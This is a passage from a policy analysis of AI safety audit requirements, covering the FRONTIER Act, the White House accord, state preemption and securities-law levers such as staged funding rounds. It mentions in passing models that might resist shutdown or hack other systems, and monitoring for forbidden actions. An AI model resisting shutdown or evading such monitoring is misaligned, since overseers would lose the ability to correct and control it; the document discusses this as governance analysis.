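All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the Illinois law, the spending test would cover a start-up that had earned $80 million but spent $3 billion on its models. A start-up that had spent the same amount but sold nothing would not need an audit, because it must meet both the revenue and spending tests. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous abilities cheaper to develop, Congress would have to pass another law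 to cover developers below the thresholds.

The bill's yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the work, and judges whether the company substantially complied with its framework. Unlike the state laws, the bill requires a federal official to set minimum requirements for every framework. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials see the full report, since one clause gives them the redacted version and another requires the company to send an unredacted copy.

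For the largest developers, an IVO would also assess whether the company's precautions are good enough. It would report at least every six months and would have to cover internal deployment. The government and the company would receive each report at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

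If an IVO learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. This requirement would address outdated audits better than any rule now in force.

The standard for these assessments is more doubtful. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose an IVO expects $500 billion of benefits from a model and thinks it has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is:

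0.02 × $10 trillion = $200 billion

The model would pass, although many people would not accept a 1 in 50 chance of such a disaster. Both estimates would also be very uncertain, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a high estimate of the benefits.

A developer could also choose its own IVO, which again creates the risk that it would pick a lenient one. To limit this risk, the bill would require officials to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for a careless assessment would be losing the license.

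A bad assessment would not by itself stop a developer. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it leaves the rules on when a company must make corrections to later regulations. If an IVO believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use for up to 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a formal finding. Defying such an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to ten years in prison.

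The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A later law that cut off a developer's funding for the same reason might conflict with this clause unless the law expressly referred to it.

By 9 September, Congress had only referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would close the gap over corrections. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

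Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto their bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has objected to anything that might slow the industry. A stricter audit bill therefore seems more likely to pass the House than to become law.

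Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a system closer to drug licensing. Under her National AI Charter Act, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress's approval. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. This would give the federal government much more control than an audit would, but it would also make each large company's permission to operate a political decision.

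### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a one-page document that describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they might hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
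4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to the structure listed companies use for their accounts, but no law requires it. The accord does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. According to the National Law Review, it names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Developers that already work with outside evaluators might be able to count them as auditors, even if their assignments are narrow. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

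On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced a timetable. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its internal controls in place. The companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to convene by 31 January to review their compliance, according to CNA.

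These dates at least let outsiders notice a broken promise. But a company may hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for its controls exist, and it can meet every deadline with a very shallow audit.

### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim this clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

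The June draft would have frozen a wider range of state laws than the July bill, but only for three years, while the July bill has no time limit. Critics sometimes confuse the two. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, attacked the FRONTIER Act for the three-year freeze at a debate in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill's permanent ban gives him more reason to worry, at least about frontier safety.

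Supporters of preemption want to spare companies a different rule in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

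For those developers, protecting secrets is a better reason than cost to have one national audit. If ten states each required a separate $1 million audit, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay the $10 million. But ten auditors would have access to its secrets, and its engineers would have to answer the same questions ten times. Only Illinois currently requires an audit, so this problem is still hypothetical.

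OpenAI has favored building a national standard by having states pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". The approach fits the parts of the FRONTIER Act that resemble the Illinois law, such as the yearly compliance audit. It does not commit OpenAI to supporting the bill's licensed IVOs or emergency orders, which no state law has.

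Opponents of preemption say states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" when he objected to the June draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. A state backstop also matters after a federal law passes, because a later administration could stop enforcing that law. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this risk by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal rules.

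The bill's ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first yearly audit. California could be unable to enforce SB 53 for months before anything replaced it. A simple remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

So far Congress has refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defense bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law this way, according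 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that the order does not repeal any state law, though a court might still strike one down.

Political pressure can stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

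Trahan's November revision would replace the ban with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. This would let Illinois keep a stronger audit, but it may be unclear which law is more protective. For example, one state might require a yearly audit with a full public report, while federal law required two audits a year with more redactions. Lawyers could reasonably argue that either is stronger, so the bill would need to specify who decides and whether to compare laws as a whole or duty by duty.

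### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who it covers | Who checks, and with what access | Standard and timing | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: binding, with audits from 2028 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | A private auditor the developer hires; the law sets access rules | Compliance, mostly with the developer's own framework; yearly | The law sets reporting and publication duties | Fines, with a separate amount for repeat violations |
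| California SB 53: binding since January 2026 | The same | No auditor | The developer's own framework | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | Much the same | No auditor; a state office oversees disclosures | The developer's own framework | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
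| California SB 813 and AB 1405: regulate auditors only | AI auditors in California | Registered or state-approved auditors, if a company hires one | Depends on the law the audit concerns; no required timing | Depends on the audit | Loss of registration or approval |
| EU AI Act: binding, with enforcement since August 2026 | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; more duties above 10^25 operations | Officials or their experts; documents, the model and source code | The Act's own duties; whenever officials ask | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
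| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit: a bill | Large developers, mainly by spending | A private auditor the developer hires; all necessary records, systems and staff | The developer's framework, with federal minimum requirements; yearly | Officials and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment: a bill | Very large developers | A licensed IVO the developer chooses; unredacted records, systems and staff | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; at least every six months | Officials in full, the public with redactions | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
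| White House accord: a promise | Six signatories | An auditor the company chooses; no access rules | The company's own controls; no required frequency | The board committee | None |

### One developer under every rule

The hypothetical developer from earlier has $8 billion in yearly revenue, and its staff used a new model from 2 March to 14 April before anyone tested it. Suppose this happens in 2028 and the company's safety framework had promised a test before any internal use. The company does business in all three states and the EU, has signed the White House accord, and has spent $25 billion on AI over three years.

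In California and New York, the company has broken its own framework, but neither state requires an auditor to check. The states might find out from the employee who noticed, or from a careful reading of the company's reports. California could then seek up to $1 million for the violation, and New York a similar amount for a first offense. A California-approved IVO might have found the gap, but hiring one would have been voluntary.

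In Illinois, the auditor should find the violation during the yearly audit by comparing access logs with test records. If the audit takes place in December, the state may not learn of the violation until eight months after the testing gap ended.

The EU probably can't regulate the model while the company uses it only inside the United States. Once the company offers it in Europe, the AI Office can ask for the test records. If the company refuses or misleads the office, the fine could reach 3 percent of $8 billion, or $240 million.

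Under the accord, the outside auditor might report the gap to the board committee, which could order a change. Nobody else outside the company would have to learn of the gap.

If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, both the yearly auditor and the IVO would examine the company's internal deployment. The IVO would report within six months, or sooner if the discovery overturned one of its earlier findings. A fine of $1 million a day for 43 days would total $43 million. If the late test revealed an imminent danger, the government could suspend the model's use. The three state laws, including Illinois's audit requirement, would no longer apply, although Trahan's revision would keep them in force wherever they were stronger.

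If the company had gained $500 million by skipping the test, as in the earlier example on penalties, the maximum European fine would be less than half of its gain, and the federal fine less than a tenth. The company would profit even if regulators caught it every time, unless it also lost customers or investors because of the finding.

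## Where an audit requirement could attach to fundraising

A developer that can pay a fine and still profit might take an audit more seriously if it needed one to raise money. Developers get money from private investors, public share sales, lenders and sometimes governments, and a different body controls each source. As of late 2026, no American rule makes a safety audit a condition of funding from any of these sources. The table shows who could add such a requirement.

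| Source of money | Who could require an audit, and how | What would happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Private placement | Congress by law; the SEC partly, by changing its exemption rules | Buyers could demand their money back |
| First public share sale | Congress by law; the banks that sell the shares, by contract | The sale could not go ahead |
| Exchange listing | The exchange, with the SEC's approval | A period to comply, then removal from the exchange |
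| Yearly reporting | Congress by law; possibly the SEC by rule | Penalties, and no quick share sales |
| Loans and bonds | Lenders, by contract | Higher interest, no further lending, or early repayment |
| Investor contracts | Investors, by contract | Investors could keep their money |
| Public and sovereign funds | A legislature, or the fund's own board | No investment, or a sale of existing shares |

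### More scrutiny for small sums than for large ones

American securities law already requires more scrutiny as a company raises more money, but only for small companies. Regulation Crowdfunding lets a company sell shares online to the general public. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* gives the current thresholds, which are based on how much the company raised in the previous 12 months.

| Amount raised | Minimum check of the company's accounts |
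|---|---|
| Up to $124,000 | The chief executive certifies them |
| Up to $618,000 | An independent accountant reviews them, which is less thorough than an audit |
| Up to $1.235 million | An independent accountant audits them, or reviews them if this is the company's first crowdfunding and it has no audited accounts |
| Up to $5 million | An independent accountant audits them |

The $5 million crowdfunding limit was still in force in November, although an SEC commissioner had raised the possibility of increasing it to $20 million, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Raises Prospect Of $20 Million Crowdfunding Limit* (2026).

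Companies that raise billions usually rely on Regulation D. Under its Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, who include large institutions and people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. If it sells only to accredited investors, it can decide what information to give them, as long as it doesn't mislead them, according to the SEC's *Private Placements under Regulation D*. It must also send the SEC a short notice within 15 days of the first sale. Investors often ask for audited accounts, but the rule doesn't require them for these sales.

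An AI developer can raise $20 billion from wealthy investors without an audit, while a bakery raising $2 million through crowdfunding needs one. Companies raised about $2.15 trillion under Regulation D in 2024, according to Goodwin's *It Is Time To Revisit Regulation A*. They raised only $896 million under Regulation A, a simplified form of public offering with a limit of $75 million a year. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it sold any shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so an audit condition that applied only to public share sales would not have covered any of that money.

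The SEC reasons that accredited investors can look after themselves or afford the loss. This makes sense for a bad investment, but an investor's wealth doesn't protect anyone else from a dangerous model. A scale for AI developers could copy the structure of the crowdfunding rules without this reasoning. For example, a developer raising less than $100 million in a year might need only a signed statement from its managers about their safety controls. A developer raising between $100 million and $1 billion might need an AAL-1 audit, and one raising more might need an AAL-2 audit.

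Someone would also have to check the paperwork before the company received the money. In a sample of 362 offerings from the first 13 months of crowdfunding, almost half of the companies failed to file complete accounts that met the required standard.

The SEC could add an audit condition to Rule 506(b), but a developer might be able to avoid it. The SEC's *Private Placements* (2024) describes the rule as a "safe harbor", a set of clear conditions that guarantee a company qualifies for a broader exemption in the Securities Act. A developer selling to a few sophisticated investors could rely directly on the broader exemption, which only Congress can change. State regulators can't fill the gap, because federal law bars them from requiring registration of Rule 506(b) sales and lets them ask only for notices and fees.

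In 2010 Congress told the SEC to bar "bad actors", such as companies whose executives have been convicted of securities fraud, from using Rule 506. Congress could also bar developers that refuse a required audit, and extend the bar to the broader exemption.

For now, the SEC is making private investment easier. In September it asked for comments on letting more people qualify as accredited investors, including accountants and anyone who passes a new exam of about 75 questions, according to National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor*. This change would let more people invest in AI developers without any right to a disclosure document.

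### Registration and the banks that sell the shares

Before a company first sells shares to the general public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, that includes audited accounts. SEC staff send the company questions and check whether the statement is complete and accurate, but they don't judge whether the business is safe. The company can't complete the sale until the statement takes effect, and the SEC can stop the sale if the statement is misleading.

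Some states used to block share offerings that officials considered too risky. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering for this reason. Congress ended this kind of state review for exchange-listed shares in 1996, so California can't make an AI audit a condition of registering a listed company's shares, although it could require one under an ordinary safety law. The SEC proposed in May 2026 to end state review for all registered offerings, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Blue Sky Preemption And Shelf Registration Reform* explains.

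Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, could ask for an audit without any new law. They can be liable for false statements in the registration statement unless they investigated it with reasonable care. They already protect themselves by asking the company's accountants for a "comfort letter" about its financial figures, and could ask an AI auditor for a similar letter about the company's safety claims.

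Underwriters have little power over the leading developers. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, it used 22 banks and told some of them to assign no more than four bankers each. The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that banks and investors seemed to have little choice but to accept the company's terms. The banks shared more than half a billion dollars in fees, and one that insisted on an extra audit could have lost its share to a less demanding bank.

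### Exchange rules and yearly reports

A stock exchange can also set conditions for listing, subject to the SEC's approval. Congress used this method in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the SEC to make exchanges require listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors.

A stock exchange that required audits on its own would be in a weaker position. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that asked listed companies to disclose the diversity of their boards and, if they had few diverse directors, to explain why. A federal appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight in December 2024 because it was not closely enough related to the purposes of securities law. The legal case for an AI audit rule would be stronger, since a serious safety failure could destroy much of a developer's value. But exchanges compete for large listings, and one that required an audit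 might lose them. Removing a company from the exchange for not complying would also hurt the shareholders the rule is meant to protect.

Yearly reporting is probably the best existing place for an audit of public companies, because it recurs and would cover Alphabet and Meta as well as newly listed developers. In The Korea Times, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposes using it this way. She wants securities rules modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley for critical AI safety controls, with continuous oversight, regular assessments by independent auditors, and regulatory scrutiny of material weaknesses. She expects public listings to help politically, because ordinary people's pensions will depend on these companies avoiding disasters.

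Under this model, a material weakness would mean bad publicity but no loss of funding. A missing report would affect funding more directly, because public companies must file their reports on time to use Form S-3, a short registration form that lets them sell more shares quickly. If the safety audit were a compulsory part of the yearly report, a developer without an audit would lose this option. The SEC's May proposals would keep the requirement for timely reports but allow one filing a year to be up to a week late, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform*.

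Another SEC proposal from May would make Zhang's plan harder to carry out. It would exempt more companies from the outside audit of financial controls under section 404(b). A newly listed company of any size would be exempt for at least 60 months, up from 12 now, according to the SEC (2026). The law firm Cleary (2026) notes that very large companies would qualify for this relief for the first time. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, a developer that listed in November 2026 might not need the audit until late 2031. A safety audit attached to section 404(b) would be delayed too, so lawmakers should give it its own starting date.

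The exemption would cover about 81 percent of reporting companies, which account for only 6.5 percent of the market by value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. For most of them, the savings may well be worth the loss of scrutiny. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant such relief as temporary help for new companies, but the SEC would make it the permanent default. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by October.

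### Loans and bonds

Lenders often have more contractual protection than shareholders. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out that a lender can negotiate reporting duties, veto rights and events that trigger a penalty, while buyers of Anthropic's shares got only a warning about the risks. A lender could add a covenant (a promise in the loan agreement) that the developer must deliver a safety audit every year.

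The covenant's effect would depend on its penalty. Suppose a hypothetical developer borrows $5 billion, and a missed audit raises its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point:

$5 billion × 0.0025 = $12.5 million a year

Some existing loans adjust the interest rate according to a borrower's environmental record, usually by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. A large AI company could easily pay a rate increase of that size to avoid an embarrassing audit report. A covenant that let the lender stop lending would be much stronger, but the borrower would resist it.

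American courts generally don't treat ordinary bank loans as securities, so an SEC rule might not cover them. The company that builds a data center often borrows the money for it and rents the building to the AI developer. A law about developers' own borrowing wouldn't apply to this debt unless it also covered financing for projects built mainly for a developer's use.

### Investors' own conditions

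Private investors can already make an audit a closing condition, a requirement that must be met before they have to hand over their money. They have used similar conditions with AI developers for other purposes. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

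Investors investigate a company before signing a deal, a process called due diligence. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that due diligence can help govern AI. Investors would examine factors such as the quality of a developer's models, data and security, and careful developers would raise money more easily. The paper calls for standard disclosures so that investors can compare companies.

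Their model of an investor's decision is:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

*RAV* is the risk-adjusted value of the investment, *E*(*X*) is its expected value, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the possible results vary, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose an investor can pay $10 billion for a stake with an expected value of $12 billion, and that before an audit *σ* is $8 billion and *λ* is 0.5. The stake is worth only 12 − (0.5 × 8) = $8 billion to the investor, who refuses to buy it. If a good audit reduced *σ* to $3 billion, the stake would be worth $10.5 billion, and the investor would buy it. The developer would then want an audit even if no law required one.

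In a boom, however, investors worry less about risk. If *λ* is only 0.1, the stake is worth $11.2 billion without the audit, so the investor buys it anyway. Tomei and colleagues recognize that *λ* falls when people are excited about AI. They also say that the formula leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it, and that markets alone can't protect society.

Tomei and colleagues' main example is BP, whose Deepwater Horizon accident in 2010 spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The company lost $105 billion in market value and paid $65 billion for cleanup and legal claims. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more and to spend $5 billion a year on moving toward cleaner energy. But this pressure came after the disaster, so the case is better evidence that investors react to large losses than that they prevent them. BP also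 sharply cut its planned spending on cleaner energy in 2025.

A more automatic approach would place funding in escrow, where a neutral party would hold it until the developer met agreed conditions. In one proposal, hardware records would prove how much computing power the developer used, and a secure program would watch its models for forbidden actions. If either check failed, the system would stop the money within milliseconds.

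A critic replied that the proposal confuses two kinds of funding. Safety donors mostly support universities, nonprofits and small research teams, while frontier developers pay for their own safety work, so a condition on donations would have little effect on the developers. The critic thought verifying computing power was promising but better suited to government regulation. This is a good objection to using donations, but escrow could still work for ordinary investments. The instant cutoff is harder to defend, because a faulty sensor could stop the company from paying its staff, and most audit findings need human judgment.

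### Public and sovereign money

A government can attach conditions to its own money more easily than to anyone else's. American universities, nonprofits and local governments that spend $1 million or more in federal grants and similar awards in a year must have an audit of how they used the money. Congress could set a similar condition for any public investment in a frontier developer, and a developer that didn't want the audit would have to turn down the investment.

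Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for a national government, have also backed AI developers. Funds from Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic while it was private. A legislature or fund board could tell managers to buy shares only in audited developers, but such a rule is hard to apply to very large companies. Norway's fund has long excluded some companies on ethical grounds. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because the existing rules might have forced the fund to sell shares in the largest American technology companies.

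### Proposals prompted by the public listings

Anthropic's share sale led several writers to propose ways of using the capital markets to make AI safer. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, divides a company's self-regulation into making rules, applying them and monitoring the results. He thinks Anthropic does the first two fairly well but is still vulnerable in its monitoring. He notes that in scandals from Enron to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. He therefore considers Anthropic's work on developing an outside evaluator especially important.

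Anthropic's corporate form could make such an evaluator harder to remove. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its conduct affects. OpenAI's main business has the same form. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets such a company require regular outside certification in its charter. Removing that requirement would take a shareholder vote, which is harder than ending a contract, but a small group that controls most of the votes could still remove it.

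Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive. A prospectus describes harm to other people only as a possible cost to the company. The new statement would describe the harm to everyone else. It would also identify who checks the AI's work and whether they have enough time, records and authority to overrule it. He and the charity Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks that could help show what a prospectus leaves out. His examples include people wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and a doctor whose skills declined because they relied too much on AI.

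The statement would give an auditor specific claims to check, such as whether a human reviewer had ever overruled the AI. Without an audit, the statement might become another long list of warnings. The idea suits public benefit corporations best, because Delaware already requires them to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have served their wider purpose.

An essay in Common Dreams called on Congress to ban public share sales by frontier developers until the next Congress could create a licensing system. Under that system, a developer would need a federal license to sell shares to the public. To get one, it would have to accept independent evaluation before deployment, carry insurance, and let officials pause its training.

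Until then, the essay proposed that the SEC delay Anthropic's sale until the company disclosed several facts, including whether its computing contracts let it pause for safety without penalty. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's $75 billion sale in June because of gaps in the company's financial records. Both sales went ahead.

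The essay points out that Congress has required some companies to get official approval before issuing securities. It once did so for railroads and utility holding companies, and still does for many electric utilities. These laws let officials consider the public's interests as well as investors'. But officials mostly assessed whether a company would remain financially able to provide its service, which is much easier to judge than the danger of a new AI model.

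A condition on public sales alone could also make developers less open, because those that could raise enough money privately would stay private, where they have to disclose less. So the license would need to cover large private sales too.

### Whether securities law is the right tool

The SEC's mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital. Critics can reasonably object that this mission does not include protecting bystanders from a dangerous model. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $900 billion causes $10 trillion of damage and collapses, its shareholders lose $900 billion, or 9 percent of the damage, and other people bear most of the rest. Even perfectly informed investors would therefore accept more risk than the public should.

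Congress can use securities law to protect people other than investors. In 2010 it required companies to disclose whether minerals in their products might have financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some companies also had to get an independent audit of their reports. A federal appeals court later ruled that making companies say their products had not been found "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then stopped expecting the audit unless a company chose to call its products conflict free. An AI audit law should therefore avoid making companies describe their models in words the government chooses.

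Disclosure is also different from a safety check. A developer can tell investors that its models might resist being shut down and then sell them shares, and the SEC would have no reason to object if the warning was accurate. An audit could confirm that the company's description was fair, but someone else would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

The SEC could probably require a developer to disclose whether it had been audited, because investors would want to know. It would find it much harder to require the audit itself, or to block a securities sale because of a bad result. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Georgiev uses this doctrine to question the SEC's plan to relax its rules, and opponents of a compulsory AI audit could use it too.

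A law could solve this problem by dividing the work between an AI regulator and the SEC. The AI regulator would set the audit standard and issue a dated certificate to each developer that completed its audit. The SEC would only check that a valid certificate was attached to the registration statement, yearly report or private-sale notice, so its staff would not need to understand frontier models. Developers would have to file the private-sale notice before the first payment instead of 15 days after it.

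### A hypothetical $10 billion round

Investors could combine several of these ideas by paying in stages. Suppose a private developer agrees to sell $10 billion of new shares at a fixed price and spends $500 million a month more than it earns.

| Payment | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion at signing | The developer signs a list of its models and accepts an AAL-2 audit | The investors |
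| $3 billion after the audit | The auditor delivers a complete report, whatever its conclusion | The AI regulator, which confirms that the auditor had the agreed access |
| $3 billion after repairs | The developer has fixed every serious finding | A different auditor, with a three-person panel to settle disputes within 30 days |

The regulator picks both auditors at random from an approved list, and the investors pay them a fixed fee. The contract defines a serious finding as a flaw that could let someone steal the weights or let staff use an untested model.

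The audit takes four months. The auditor finds that 40 former contractors can still access the model weights, and that staff used 9 of 59 sampled models before testing them. The developer has completed its audit, so it receives the second payment despite these findings. It closes the contractors' accounts in a day and changes its software to block untested models. The second auditor waits 60 days, checks a new sample and finds no violations. The last payment arrives about seven months after signing.

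The developer could try to game this arrangement by leaving its riskiest project off the list, or by using the first $4 billion to train a dangerous model before the auditor finishes. The contract should therefore cover any model the developer trains during the audit, and the auditor should compare the list with computing records. The developer might also borrow $3 billion elsewhere instead of making the repairs. At 10 percent interest, this would cost $300 million a year, so withholding the last payment would put much less pressure on the company than the payment's size suggests. To prevent this, other lenders and investors would have to apply the same condition, which is the best reason to put it in a law.

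Investors would have their own reasons to cheat, depending on how the value of the shares changed after signing. If the shares fell by 40 percent, the last $3 billion would buy shares worth only $1.8 billion, and investors could save $1.2 billion by insisting that the repairs were incomplete. If the shares rose by 50 percent, the same payment would buy shares worth $4.5 billion, and investors would want to call the repairs finished or waive the condition. They would therefore be most lenient with a booming company, which might well be the one building the most powerful models. The contract should let neither side decide whether the repairs are complete, and should require the regulator's consent to any waiver.

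Auditors could be too lenient because they hope to work at the company, or exaggerate small problems to appear thorough. The regulator could discourage both by publishing how often later checks contradicted each auditor. Officials might also delay a decision in order to extract a political favor. If they missed a 30-day deadline, an independent judge should decide whether to release the money.

A delay could itself be dangerous. The first payment lasts eight months, so a nine-month audit would leave the developer short of money for salaries and security. The contract could let the developer use $200 million of the last payment at any time, but only to fix problems the auditor finds.

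## How an audit requirement would affect raising capital

Under an audit requirement, a developer would pay the auditor's fee and perhaps face some delay. The requirement could also change the return that investors demand, and some developers would arrange their finances to avoid being audited. Nobody has measured these effects for AI safety audits. The closest evidence comes from American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required yearly checks of their financial controls.

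### Fees

Small companies pay proportionally more for an audit, because much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Iliev (2010) measured this in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in outside investors' hands could postpone the Section 404 checks, while slightly larger ones had to comply from late 2004. Companies just above and just below the threshold were otherwise similar, so a difference in their costs was probably due to the rule. Some companies had deliberately stayed below the threshold, which could distort the comparison, so Iliev also sorted companies by their earlier size.

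Compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold, adding about $700,000 on average. These companies also reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended. On balance, though, the rule lowered the market value of small companies.

Iliev studied the first year of compliance, when costs are usually highest. In 2007 regulators told auditors to focus on the controls most likely to miss a material error. A later SEC survey found that the average yearly cost of complying with section 404 fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million for companies that needed an outside audit of their controls. AI audits might also become cheaper as auditors learn which checks are useful.

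For a very large developer, even an expensive audit would cost little compared with the money it raises. Anthropic's public share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The table compares a sale of that size with a hypothetical $500 million round. The $1 million fee is the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit, and the $50 million fee is deliberately pessimistic.

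| Cost | $81.3 billion sale | $500 million round |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million audit | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| $50 million audit | 0.06% | 10% |
| Three-month delay at 10% a year | About $2 billion, or 2.5% | $12.5 million, or 2.5% |

Anthropic paid much more than $50 million for other parts of the sale. The underwriters' fee was $550 million, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The share price was also low compared with the market price a day later. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares at $83, and they ended their first day of trading at $97.17, a difference of about $13.6 billion, or more than 270 audits at $50 million each.

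### Delay

The figure for delay in the table comes from multiplying the amount raised by a yearly return and the length of the wait:

$81.3 billion × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ $2 billion

This is what the money could have earned in three months if the company had put all of it to use at once. A company with plenty of cash would lose less, because it could pay for its plans in the meantime. The investors would still have their money and could earn something on it elsewhere, so the loss to the economy would be smaller than $2 billion.

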